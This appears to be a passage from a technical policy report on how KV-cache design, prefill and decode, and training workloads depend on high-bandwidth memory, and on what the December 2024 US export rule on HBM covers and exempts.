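In the original design of attention, every query head had its own keys and values. Under that design, Llama 3 70B would store 64 sets per layer instead of 8, and the example server would hold 53 sessions. Because its heads share sets, Llama 3 70B uses less cache per token than the much smaller Llama 2 13B, which doesn't share them (0.33 megabytes against 0.82 at 16 bits, by Singh's figures).

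DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves more memory by storing one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer. Singh puts the 2024 DeepSeek-V2 model at 69 kilobytes per token, about a fifth of Llama 3 70B's figure. The more recent GLM-5.2 also uses latent attention, and the dimensions in *FlashOffloading* (2026) work out to 95 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. The cache still grows with every token, so a million tokens would take 95 gigabytes, more than the entire memory of an H100.

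These designs work best when the developer trains the model with them from the start. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) converted an existing 7-billion-weight model to latent attention, then trained it on a further 3 billion tokens to recover from the change. The converted model was substantially worse than the original at reasoning and at finding information in long texts. The paper promotes a rival method, and 3 billion tokens is very little training, so a more careful conversion might do better. Still, an operator who downloads a model with a large cache can't easily shrink it this way.

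### Sparse attention saves reading more than space

Sparse attention reads only the parts of the cache that seem relevant to the current token. In GLM-5.2, a small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens and picks 2,048 of them (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, 2026). The system still has to store the whole cache, because the next token may need a different selection. Sparse attention therefore reduces the bandwidth and arithmetic that a long session needs, but not the memory capacity.

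Deleting tokens that seem unimportant frees space in the cache. One method that Singh reviews keeps about a quarter of the cache and nearly matches the full cache's average scores. But the model can't recover a deleted passage if a later question depends on it, and average scores don't reflect this serious weakness.

DeepSeek-V4 saves space by merging the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then reading only some of the merged entries. At a million tokens of context, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and 27% as much arithmetic per token.

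DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, goes further. Only 4 of its 40 layers produce a cache that covers the whole context, and most of the others reuse it. Three of those four layers store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. At 4 bits per number, these entries take up 890 bytes per token. A session of a million tokens needs about 0.9 gigabytes, less than the example model needs for 8,192 tokens.

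If V4.1-Flash's 552 billion main weights also took 4 bits each, they would take up 276 gigabytes of the eight-chip server's memory. The remaining memory would hold about 400 sessions of a million tokens each, compared with three for the older model. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash, the smaller model in the V4 series, but V4.1-Flash also has almost twice as many weights and more training data, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the compression reduces quality.

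### Layers with a fixed amount of memory

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table, which the model updates with each new token. Sliding-window attention also limits the cache to a fixed size by keeping only the latest tokens, often 128.

A table of fixed size can hold only a limited number of associations, though, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts at about 128 for each head in a typical design. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that models with only basic linear attention are worse at retrieving details from long texts. Most developers therefore build hybrids in which a minority of layers, often one in four, keep a full cache.

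*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares three 25-billion-weight models trained on the same amount of text. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer, with either linear or sliding-window attention in the rest. On nine standard tests, the full-attention model averaged 49.9%, the sliding-window hybrid 51.2% and the linear hybrid 53.8%. The linear hybrid scored higher than the full-attention model on every test except one of the two coding tests.

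The saving therefore does not seem to hurt performance on ordinary tasks, at least at this size. But these tests cover knowledge, mathematics, languages and coding, mostly with short prompts, so they barely measure how well the model finds one detail in a million tokens. A fixed-size table should do worst at that task, and the team keeps the full-attention layers partly for long contexts.

For models of about 7 billion weights with 256,000 tokens of context, *ZGCM-1* (2026) gives a cache size of 32 gibibytes with full attention, 7 with a linear hybrid, and 5 with a sliding-window hybrid that has fewer full-attention layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists 69 linear-attention layers and 24 latent-attention layers in Kimi K3, so the model combines both ways of saving memory.

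Kimi K3 needs about a 13th of the cache that Llama 3 70B needs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that it needs a 107th of the cache of a model of the same depth and width with full attention. That comparison makes the savings look larger than they are, because the full-attention model wouldn't share keys and values between heads, as even Llama 3 70B does. Short chats benefit less, since below about 8,000 tokens Kimi K3's fixed tables take up more space than its growing cache.

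The table shows how much cache several models need for a million tokens. The Qwen figure comes from *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), and the Kimi K3 figure assumes a typical size for its compressed lists. All the figures are for 16-bit caches except DeepSeek's, which is mostly 4-bit.

| Model | How it stores earlier tokens | Cache for a million tokens (GB) |
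|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Keys and values shared by groups of eight heads | 328 |
| GLM-5.2 | Latent attention in every layer | 95 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Full cache in one layer in four, fixed tables in the rest | 25 |
| Kimi K3 | Latent attention in about one layer in four, fixed tables in the rest | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Merged tokens, and layers that share a cache | 0.9 |

### Moving data to cheaper memory

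A server also has ordinary memory and solid-state drives, which cost far less per gigabyte than HBM, but the chips' connection to them is slow. Singh puts a current link between a chip and the rest of the server at about 64 gigabytes per second, a fiftieth of an H100's memory bandwidth. If the example server kept its 424 caches in ordinary memory and read them over eight such links, each token would take more than a second instead of 24 milliseconds.

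Between a user's messages, however, the server can move the cache to cheaper memory. Loading a 1.34-gigabyte cache back over one link takes about 21 milliseconds. Recomputing it would fully occupy all eight chips for at least 72 milliseconds. The restored cache is an exact copy, so moving it doesn't make the answers worse.

From a sequence of 24,000 requests, *The KV Cache Working Set* (2026) estimates that about 1 tebibyte of ordinary memory and 5 tebibytes of disk, which a single server can hold, would preserve nearly all the possible cache reuse. When *LoomKV* (2026) cut the combined memory and disk space from 1,200 to 1,040 gigabytes in one test, useful output fell from 9.4 to 4.6 requests per minute because the system had to delete caches before users came back to them.

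None of this gives active sessions more room. In another *LoomKV* test, with 2 terabytes of disk, the software allowed 16 requests at a time instead of 12. On average, fewer than one of the four extra requests was running, and most of the others were waiting for space on the GPU.

Some weights can move to cheaper memory as well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion weights in lookup tables, on top of its 552 billion main ones, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion in similar tables. The words in the text determine which entries the model will use, so the server can fetch those entries from ordinary memory before the chip needs them. Experts are harder to move because the router chooses them only when the token reaches each layer.

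### Do the savings free up memory?

Developers have used part of the savings to offer longer contexts. Li and colleagues give a maximum of 160,000 tokens for DeepSeek's models in 2025, and DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million. If V3.2 had the 160,000-token maximum, a full session on V4-Pro holds six times as much text as a full session on V3.2 but takes about 60% as much cache. The longer context therefore uses up most of the tenfold saving for users who fill the whole window, while sessions of the same length as before keep nearly all of it.

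Models have also become larger. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion weights, and Kimi K3, a year later, has 2.8 times as many. DeepSeek went from 671 billion weights in V3 to 1.6 trillion in V4-Pro. Its Flash models grew from 284 billion weights in V4 to 552 billion in V4.1, while the cache shrank to a quarter of its previous size.

For the Flash models, which change matters more depends on traffic. At 4 bits each, the additional weights take 134 gigabytes, while the smaller cache saves about 2.7 kilobytes per token. The saving offsets the additional weights at about 50 million tokens of active context for each copy of the model, such as 500 agents with 100,000 tokens each or some 6,000 chats with 8,192. The new model needs less memory than the old one only if an operator has more traffic than that.

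The savings free up memory, mainly for large providers with long sessions. A small operator still has to hold all the weights in memory, however few users it has. If one copy of Kimi K3's weights, at 4 bits, is spread over 36 H100s, each chip has about 41 gigabytes left for caches. If it is spread over 144, each chip has about 70 gigabytes left. A country with little HBM could therefore serve more users by concentrating it in a few large installations than by dividing it among many small ones.

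## Work that is limited by arithmetic: long prompts, large batches and training

Memory bandwidth limits most decoding long before arithmetic does. Accelerators use their arithmetic units much more heavily when they process prompts, train models, or decode for tens of thousands of users at once, as a few very large installations do.

### Why prompts need so much arithmetic

In prefill, the chip can read each weight once and use it for every token of the prompt. For the 70-billion-weight model with 8-bit weights on one H100, a 4,000-token prompt takes:

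*reading the weights: 70 billion bytes ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second = 21 milliseconds*

*arithmetic: 4,000 × 140 billion operations ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second = 283 milliseconds*

A long prompt has the same effect as a large batch, so arithmetic and reading the weights take equal time at about 295 tokens, the same number as in decode. Any longer prompt is compute-bound. At 4,000 tokens, the chip performs 8,000 operations for each byte of weights, compared with a threshold of 591 for 8-bit arithmetic. That threshold is twice the 16-bit figure because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast.

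Attention keeps decode memory-bound at any batch size, but it does not do this to prefill, because the chip can load a block of keys and values once and compare it with the queries of many prompt tokens. Long prompts are difficult because they need so much arithmetic, with each token attending to all the earlier ones. In this model, attention needs as much arithmetic as the weights do once a prompt reaches about 107,000 tokens. Doubling the length of a 100,000-token document roughly triples the total arithmetic.

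Newer chips and models show the same contrast between prefill and decode. Tschand and colleagues put the 8-bit threshold of NVIDIA's Rubin at 758 operations per byte. They calculated arithmetic intensities for three recent models at two batch sizes and two context lengths, and only prefill exceeded the threshold. Every part of decode had an intensity at least a hundred times lower than prefill's.

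Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap somewhat. If a model picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, a 4,000-token prompt sends only about 125 tokens to each expert. That gives 250 operations per byte, which is below the H100's threshold. Li and colleagues find that this kind of sparsity has been pushing some prefill towards the memory-bound range. Providers can avoid this by processing several prompts together. With 16,384 tokens at a time, each expert gets about 512, and the intensity rises to about 1,000 operations per byte.

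### How caching reduces prefill

Agents need much less prefill when the system keeps the KV cache between tool calls, a technique called prompt caching. If an agent makes 50 tool calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to its context, a system that reprocessed the whole context after every call would run prefill on 2.55 million tokens. With a cache, it would process only the 100,000 new tokens.

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces DeepSeek's published figures for one day of real traffic in late February 2025. Users sent 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion (56%) were already in the system's cache. The models generated 168 billion output tokens. Prefill therefore had to process 1.6 tokens for every output token, instead of 3.6 without the cache.

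The same figures imply that prefill occupied about 42% of the servers. Each eight-chip server handled 73,700 input tokens per second during prefill, including cached ones, or 14,800 output tokens per second during decode. At those rates, the day's traffic needed about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, which together match the average of 226.75 servers that DeepSeek reported. Without the cache, prefill would have needed about 218 servers, more than decode.

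Davies and colleagues write that DeepSeek provisions ten times as many servers for decode as for prefill. That ratio probably compares the size of one decode installation with that of one prefill installation, since the traffic implies a much more even split.

Cached tokens still add to prefill time. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports Huawei's tests of caching on a system that links 384 of its Ascend 910C accelerators. When 90% of each 4,096-token prompt was cached, prefill throughput rose by a factor of 2.28. It would have risen tenfold if cached tokens added no time, but the chips had to fetch the caches over a network, and the new tokens had to attend to the cached ones.

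A document that nobody has sent before isn't in any cache, so it needs a full prefill. A reasoning model's previous answer usually needs one too, because the software drops the model's intermediate steps before the next turn. This moves the answer to a different position in the text and invalidates its stored keys and values.

DeepSeek considers the arithmetic of prefill heavy enough that it redesigned a model to reduce it. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 layers take the keys and values for the long-range context from the output of the lower 20. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip the upper layers, and only those near the end of the prompt go through the whole model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 8 billion active weights per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode, so the design cuts the arithmetic of prefill nearly in half.

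Caching also lowers the arithmetic intensity of the remaining prefill. If a tool returns only 200 tokens, the chip performs 400 operations per byte of weights, too few for arithmetic to be the limit on an H100, unless the software combines several such requests. When an agent's tool results are short and its context is largely cached, most of the remaining work is decode.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

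An operator who runs prefill and decode on separate machines can choose a group size that suits each phase. In the Huawei test, 96 accelerators ran prefill in six groups of 16, and 160 ran decode as a single group. A small group is enough for prefill because one long prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy. Decode benefits from a large group because it can process tokens from many more users together.

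Huawei sends the prompt's KV cache to the decode machines over a different network from the one used for decoding, and a background process schedules the transfers so that users already receiving answers don't have to wait. The transfer happens only once per request, and it is small for a model with latent attention. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the cache for a 5,000-token prompt is 0.35 gigabytes.

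The split of machines between prefill and decode depends on the traffic. One setup in Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations*, a list from a benchmark for agents, runs V4.1-Flash on eight Rubin GPUs, four for prefill and four for decode.

When prefill runs on separate machines, those machines don't need very fast memory. In the example above, the H100 has 283 milliseconds to read 70 gigabytes of weights, so 250 gigabytes per second would be enough. That is less than the bandwidth of the L4, which has no HBM. The H100 also writes intermediate results to memory and reads them back, but even if this quadrupled the traffic, it would need less than a third of its bandwidth. For this reason, Huawei has designed a prefill chip with cheaper memory.

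This could stretch a limited supply of HBM. If DeepSeek had run its prefill on chips without HBM but with the same arithmetic rate, it would have needed HBM in only 131 of its 227 servers. The same amount of HBM could then have supported about 1.7 times as much traffic.

### When decode runs out of arithmetic

LIMINAL, a simulation model by Davies and colleagues, estimates when decode itself becomes compute-bound. It applies the roofline formula to each step and adds the time chips spend waiting for each other. Its standard chip resembles NVIDIA's Blackwell, with 96 gigabytes of memory, 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a compute-bound threshold of about 560 operations per byte.

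At a batch size of 32, decode reaches about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3. With very small batches, the arithmetic units are busy at most 1% of the time. Davies and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is rarely the bottleneck. They find a few exceptions, mainly DeepSeek-V3 with short contexts, when the batch is as large as memory allows.

A chip of this kind takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so a memory-bound system with full memory gives each user about 42 tokens per second. In the simulation, DeepSeek-V3 on 128 chips with 4,000 tokens of context gives each user only 17, because about 88,000 users share the system and the arithmetic for all of them takes longer than reading the memory. At 128,000 tokens of context, only about 2,700 users fit, and each gets 41 tokens per second.

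Eight chips also give each user 41 tokens per second at the shorter context, because the weights leave too little memory for a large batch. DeepSeek-V3 becomes compute-bound only in a large installation. Its unusually small cache lets many users fit, and its latent attention performs many operations on each byte. Llama 3.1 405B slows down in the same way at 4,000 tokens, but by less, falling to 28 tokens per second on 128 chips.

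In practice, latent attention is also typically compute-bound in decode on the H800 and Huawei's Ascend 910, according to *AMLA* (2025). Huawei reports that, when compute-bound, attention uses 67% of an H800's arithmetic rate and 65% of an Ascend die's.

NVIDIA's H20 has the same low arithmetic rate as the H20-3e and somewhat less bandwidth, so it reaches its arithmetic limit at far fewer operations per byte than the H800. Its 8-bit threshold is 74 operations per byte. The Chinese AI company StepFun calculates in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3's attention performs 512 operations per byte. At 8,000 tokens of context and mid-2025 rental prices, attention for a million output tokens would cost 5 cents on the H800 and 13 cents on the H20. For Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has a larger cache and needs less arithmetic, it would cost 14 cents on the H800 and 5 cents on the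 H20. These are theoretical costs for chips running at their limits.

Small installations stay memory-bound even on the H20. *Think Before You Grid-Search* estimates that a DeepSeek-V3.2-style model serving 64 users on 16 of these chips performs about 11 operations per byte during decode, because the chips read many experts for few tokens.

### What DeepSeek and Huawei achieve

Large providers of mixture-of-experts models avoid this waste by spreading the experts over many chips. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) describes DeepSeek's decode installation as 144 H800s with about two experts on each. In every layer, each chip sends its users' tokens to the chips with the right experts and then collects the results.

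If each of the 144 chips serves 128 users, a step processes 18,432 tokens and each expert receives about 576 of them. That is 1,152 operations per byte, almost twice the H800's threshold. On a single server with 16 users, an expert receives half a token per step on average.

Yuan and Long cite 620 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 on one server with eight H100s, which corresponds to 0.6% of the chips' 16-bit arithmetic rate. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 tokens per second from each eight-chip server in a group of 12, or 36 times as many. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of scale because the two tests used different software and contexts, and because Yuan and Long argue for a chip aimed at small installations.

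The table shows how close several large systems come to the arithmetic limit. All of them serve DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight models except the last, which serves StepFun's Step-3. The speeds are per accelerator, and the shares are calculated from the 8-bit arithmetic rate. The prefill shares count only arithmetic with the weights, while the decode shares also count attention, using the operation counts in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*.

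| System | Prefill (tokens/s) | Share of peak arithmetic | Decode (tokens/s) | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek in production, H800 | 4,026 | 15% | 1,850 | 15% |
| DeepSeek in a test, H800 | 7,839 | 29% | 2,325 | 17% |
| SGLang serving software, H100 | 6,288 | 24% | 2,172 | 16% |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384, Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 28% | 1,943 | 19% |
| StepFun in a test, H800 | – | – | 4,039 | 18% |

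DeepSeek runs attention at 16 bits, which takes twice as long as at 8. Adjusting for that raises the production figure for decode from 15% to about 23%. Yuan and Long give 20 to 25% for the same system, though their formula, which leaves out attention, gives only 14%. The decode shares for SGLang and Huawei would also be somewhat higher if they included tokens that the systems proposed and then rejected.

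So even the best decode systems leave at least three quarters of their arithmetic capacity unused. They don't seem to use all of their memory bandwidth either, since an H800 can read its whole memory in 24 milliseconds and DeepSeek's decode steps take about 50.

Communication between chips takes up much of the remaining time. In Huawei's comparison, DeepSeek's software on 256 H800s, with 128 tokens on each, takes 0.55 milliseconds per layer to send the tokens to the experts and collect the results, or about 32 milliseconds for the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers. CloudMatrix384, which has a faster network, takes about 17 milliseconds for the same number of tokens on 128 two-die accelerators. Operators hide part of this delay by splitting the batch in two and computing with one half while the other is in transit. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025)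 describes a later version that generates 2,400 tokens per second per chip, in which the exchange still takes about 36% of the time.

*DeepSeek-V4* offers a way to estimate this limit. In V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of network bandwidth supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second in the experts. An H800's network card carries 50 gigabytes per second, enough to support 16% of the chip's 8-bit arithmetic rate. The true limit is higher because faster links inside each server carry some of the traffic. But faster arithmetic or more memory bandwidth would still help these systems less than the roofline formula predicts, unless the network also improved.

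Faster service also moves decode further from the arithmetic limit. When Huawei cut the maximum time per token from 50 milliseconds to 15, the batch on each accelerator had to shrink from 96 to 8, and output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Because the text already exists, chips can process all the tokens of many passages in parallel. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as similar to training for this reason. A chip that processes 16,000 tokens each time it reads a 16-bit weight performs 16,000 operations per byte, 54 times the H100's threshold. Even in a model that uses one expert in 32 for each token, the figure would be 500, still above the threshold.

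The total amount of arithmetic therefore largely determines how long pretraining takes. Each token needs about six operations per active weight, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash, which has 16 billion active weights, on 45 trillion tokens. That requires about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 10,000 H100s about 13 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate.

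Pretraining does need a lot of memory capacity. Besides the weights, the chips have to store a gradient for each one, which indicates how to change it, and the optimizer's states, which are running averages of past gradients. A common recipe uses 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 for the weight
- 2 for its gradient
- 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages

Training a 70-billion-weight model takes 1.12 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 14 H100s, plus space for the intermediate results of each layer, which must be kept until the gradients are calculated. The same model fits on one H100 for inference at 8 bits.

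This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because pretraining runs on thousands of chips and developers can divide the data among them. Developers can also save memory by doing more arithmetic. DeepSeek discards most of the intermediate results between V4's layers and recomputes them when it needs them. It also divides the optimizer's work among the chips. When there are more chips than can usefully share that work, some repeat the same calculation, which takes more arithmetic but less memory overall.

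### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems. A program or another model scores the results, and the training system adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt, called a rollout, is ordinary inference and consists mostly of decode.

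Published speeds give a rough idea of how time divides between training and decode. Training a model with 37 billion active weights takes about 222 billion operations per token, so an H800 running at 40% of its 16-bit rate could process about 1,800 training tokens per second. DeepSeek's production system generates 1,850 tokens per second on the same chip. If the model were trained on every token it generated, decode would take about half of the total time.

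Decode's real share of the time is probably higher, because the number of unfinished attempts shrinks as the short ones end, until the chips are reading all the weights for a few long answers. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions these small batches as a typical problem with rollouts. If decode ran throughout at the speed Huawei measured with a batch of 8, it would take nearly 80% of the time. Developers can keep the batch full by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an earlier version of itself. These shares are estimates based on separate systems, and they leave out the time agents spend waiting for tools.

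Reinforcement learning is also growing. DeepSeek steadily increased the number of tasks and rollouts for V4.1-Flash. So more training work now has the same memory needs as serving users.

### Where a shortage of memory would fall

A shortage of HBM would affect some kinds of work much more than others, although most advanced accelerators use it for both training and inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, says HBM is critical to both.

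HBM controls would affect pretraining least. It needs enough memory to hold its data, plenty of arithmetic and a fast network, but much less memory bandwidth per operation than decode. A developer with many logic dies and little HBM could probably still pretrain a large model on chips with slower memory, at a higher cost. Prefill could also run on such chips, leaving the available HBM for decode.

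Decode has no such alternative at the same speed and scale, so a shortage of fast memory would most affect serving users and running agents. It would also slow the reinforcement learning that teaches a pretrained model to reason and use tools. A country could therefore have enough chips to pretrain an advanced model but too little fast memory to finish training it quickly or to offer it to many people.

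## What the December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory covers

Until the end of 2024, most Chinese chipmakers could buy HBM stacks without a US licence. BIS restricted these sales in a few pages of a much longer rule on chips and chipmaking equipment, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions, so Chinese firms had four more weeks to stock up. Shipments already on their way on 6 January 2025 could go ahead if completed by 3 February.

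US export rules sort goods into numbered entries. Paragraphs a and b of entry 3A090 already covered AI processors above certain limits on arithmetic performance. The December rule added paragraph c, usually written 3A090.c, to cover HBM.

### Bandwidth per square millimetre

The new paragraph covers memory with a memory bandwidth density of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

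*memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack*

If the stack comes inside a package, the rule uses the package's bandwidth and area instead. The same test applies whether or not the memory follows JEDEC's HBM standard.

Micron's *A perspective shift from computation to cognition* puts an HBM3E stack at more than 1,200 gigabytes per second. Such a stack would have to cover 600 square millimetres for its density to fall to 2. Real stacks are much smaller. The H100 has five of them along two edges of its logic die, so at least three share one edge, and chip factories can't normally print a die longer than about 33 millimetres. Each stack can therefore be at most about 11 millimetres wide. If it is roughly square, its area is about 120 square millimetres:

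*1,200 gigabytes per second ÷ 120 square millimetres = 10*

That is five times the threshold. The table applies the same rough area to the top speed of each generation.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (gigabytes/s) | Density at 120 mm² | Area at which density falls to 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 2.6 | 154 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 3.8 | 231 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 6.8 | 410 |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 10.5 | 627 |
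| HBM4 | 2,048 | 17.1 | 1,024 |

Even HBM2, from 2016, exceeds the threshold, which is consistent with BIS's statement that all HBM in production at the time of the rule exceeded it. Ordinary memory falls far below it. A DDR5 module that moves 51 gigabytes per second would have to be smaller than 26 square millimetres to exceed the threshold, but a module is a circuit board several centimetres long.

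BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would be easy to avoid. If the limit were 1,000 gigabytes per second per stack, a memory maker could replace each 1,200-gigabyte-per-second stack with two that have half the area and half the bandwidth. Each would be under the limit, and together they would take up the same space and supply data at the same rate. The actual rule would still cover them because their density would still be 10.

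A maker could stay below the density threshold by spreading the same bandwidth over a larger area, but the memory would be much less useful. A square stack with an area of 600 square millimetres is over 24 millimetres wide, so only one would fit along an edge that now holds three.

### How a US rule applies to South Korean memory

A memory stack from SK hynix or Samsung can go from a factory in South Korea to a customer in China without entering the United States. The US claims authority over such sales through its foreign direct product rules. Under these rules, a foreign-made item falls under US export law if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it, or if the factory or a major piece of its equipment is a product of such technology.

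Almost every advanced chip meets this condition. BIS concluded from supply chain data that American tools are so common in chip factories that exporters should presume any chip was made with at least one. BIS wrote this presumption for a related rule on chipmaking equipment, but the finding is about chip factories in general. The new HBM entry falls under the foreign direct product rule that BIS created for AI processors in October 2022.

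Whether a sale subject to US law needs a licence depends on the item, its destination and its recipient. An HBM sale needs one if the destination is Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also needs one if the seller knows that the stacks are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, wherever they are delivered. A Chinese firm therefore can't avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The rule also covers resales between companies inside China.

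BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of approval when the company in China has no Chinese parent. All other applications face a presumption of denial, which means BIS will refuse them unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. BIS expected the HBM controls, together with the package's new equipment rules and compliance guidance, to produce only 75 more licence applications a year.

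The rule also covers the software and technology for developing or producing HBM, so a memory maker can't send a Chinese partner its designs instead of the stacks.

The HBM control covered fewer countries than the control on processors. In December 2024, exporters also needed a licence to send advanced processors to many countries without an arms embargo, such as the United Arab Emirates. They could send bare HBM stacks to those countries without a licence unless the buyer was Chinese or another restriction applied.

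### The exception for slower memory

A seller can ship some stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China without applying for a licence if their bandwidth density is below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack with an area of 120 square millimetres must therefore have a bandwidth below 396 gigabytes per second. The fastest HBM2 would qualify at that size, but the fastest HBM2E would not. The fastest HBM2 would also fail if its stacks were smaller than 93 square millimetres.

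The exception, called License Exception HBM, has strict conditions meant to stop the stacks from going astray. Take a Chinese company that designs a chip for network equipment and wants to add slow HBM to it:

- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country, with no parent company in China.
- The chip's designer must buy the stacks directly, and other rules must not bar it from receiving them. This excludes Huawei, which has been under separate US restrictions since 2019.
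- The stacks must go straight to the plant that will package them with the logic die. Distributors can't handle them, and the plant can't be part of a facility in China that also makes advanced chips.
- The finished chip must stay under the arithmetic limits for AI processors.

The remaining conditions depend on who owns the packaging plant. An American or allied plant must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the designer. Any other plant, including a Chinese one, must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks inside before sending the chips on. If the seller shipped 10,000 stacks and 9,880 came back, the 1.2% gap would exceed the 1% limit. The seller would then have to halt further shipments until it had an explanation, and report the case to BIS if it found none within 60 days.

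The exception limits the density of each stack but not the number of stacks on a chip. Eight HBM2 stacks would supply about 2.5 terabytes per second, nearly three quarters of an H100's bandwidth, with 64 gigabytes of capacity. In principle, a Chinese designer could use the exception to build a respectable decode chip with modest arithmetic throughput. The designer would need a supplier willing to make memory several generations old, even though newer HBM earns far more. BIS probably did not have such chips in mind, since it expected only ten discrepancy reports a year under the exception.

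### Bare stacks and finished accelerators

3A090.c doesn't apply to HBM that already shares a package with a processor, as long as the package's main function is processing. It still covers HBM attached to a logic die that only controls the memory and connects it to other chips.

Once the HBM is part of a larger product, the rules for that product apply instead. For a finished accelerator, those are the limits in paragraphs a and b. At the time, these limits depended on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of the chip's arithmetic rate, and on TPP relative to the chip's area. The table shows how the rules applied to several items that a supplier might have wanted to send to a Chinese company when the December 2024 rule took effect.

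| Item | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Bare HBM3E stack | Needs a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| HBM3E stack on a die that only controls the memory | Same as a bare stack |
| HBM2 stack for a chip under the arithmetic limits | No licence if the sale meets all the conditions of the exception |
| Finished accelerator over the arithmetic limits | Falls under the processor limits, whatever its memory |
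| Finished accelerator under the arithmetic limits | Outside the HBM control, whatever its memory |
| Consumer device that contains HBM | Outside the HBM control |

The fifth row describes a real product, NVIDIA's H20. NVIDIA kept the chip's arithmetic rate low so that it could sell it in China without exceeding the processor limits. In December 2024, a Chinese company could still buy H20s with the HBM already attached, but could no longer buy the same HBM stacks for a chip of its own. The rule therefore restricts making accelerators, but does little to stop a country from acquiring memory bandwidth as part of finished ones.

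If Chinese factories can make logic dies for 100,000 accelerators but have enough HBM stacks for only 40,000, the HBM control has kept them from building 60,000 accelerators. If Chinese companies can import 60,000 foreign accelerators with the same amount of memory each, the country can serve about as many tokens as it could have without the control, though its own chip industry is smaller.

### Chipmaking or deployment?

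BIS says that Chinese AI chips depend on imported HBM and that the control is meant "to slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". It describes HBM stacks as an important part of making AI chips, which its earlier controls on processors did not cover.

Decode depends heavily on fast memory, so the rule could limit how widely China can deploy AI. Some of BIS's reasoning suggests that this was a goal. BIS explains that a processor can't reach its full capabilities unless memory capacity and bandwidth grow along with its arithmetic performance. Several of the dangers it lists, such as mass surveillance and the rapid analysis of battlefield information, come from running models.

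But BIS was also concerned about training. Two existing licence exceptions allow sales of some less powerful processors, and BIS refused to extend them to HBM because it feared that the stacks would end up in chips for training advanced models. The HBM provisions don't treat inference differently from training. If BIS had mainly wanted to limit deployment, it would also have had little reason to leave out accelerators like the H20, which are better suited to decode than to training. BIS considered the existing controls on finished products sufficient, even though they were based on arithmetic performance and not memory.

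A rule announced in November 2026 deals with the use of AI chips much more directly. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting computing power abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The HBM rule has no comparable limit on who may use a chip once it is made.

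So deployment was at most a secondary aim of the HBM rule. The rule can still greatly reduce deployment, because fewer and slower Chinese accelerators mean less inference capacity, but how much depends on how many finished accelerators China can import.

### Equipment for making HBM

The same package also restricts equipment for several steps of HBM production, because a ban on selling stacks would soon lose most of its effect if China could buy the machines to make them. Some of these steps are common to all advanced DRAM, while others create the through-silicon vias.

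| Production step | Equipment that the package covers | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for the capacitors | Tools that etch holes less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep | Sellers to certain customers and for certain uses |
| Lining the holes with an insulator | Tools that deposit certain insulators in holes more than 50 times as deep as they are wide | Sellers to certain customers and for certain uses |
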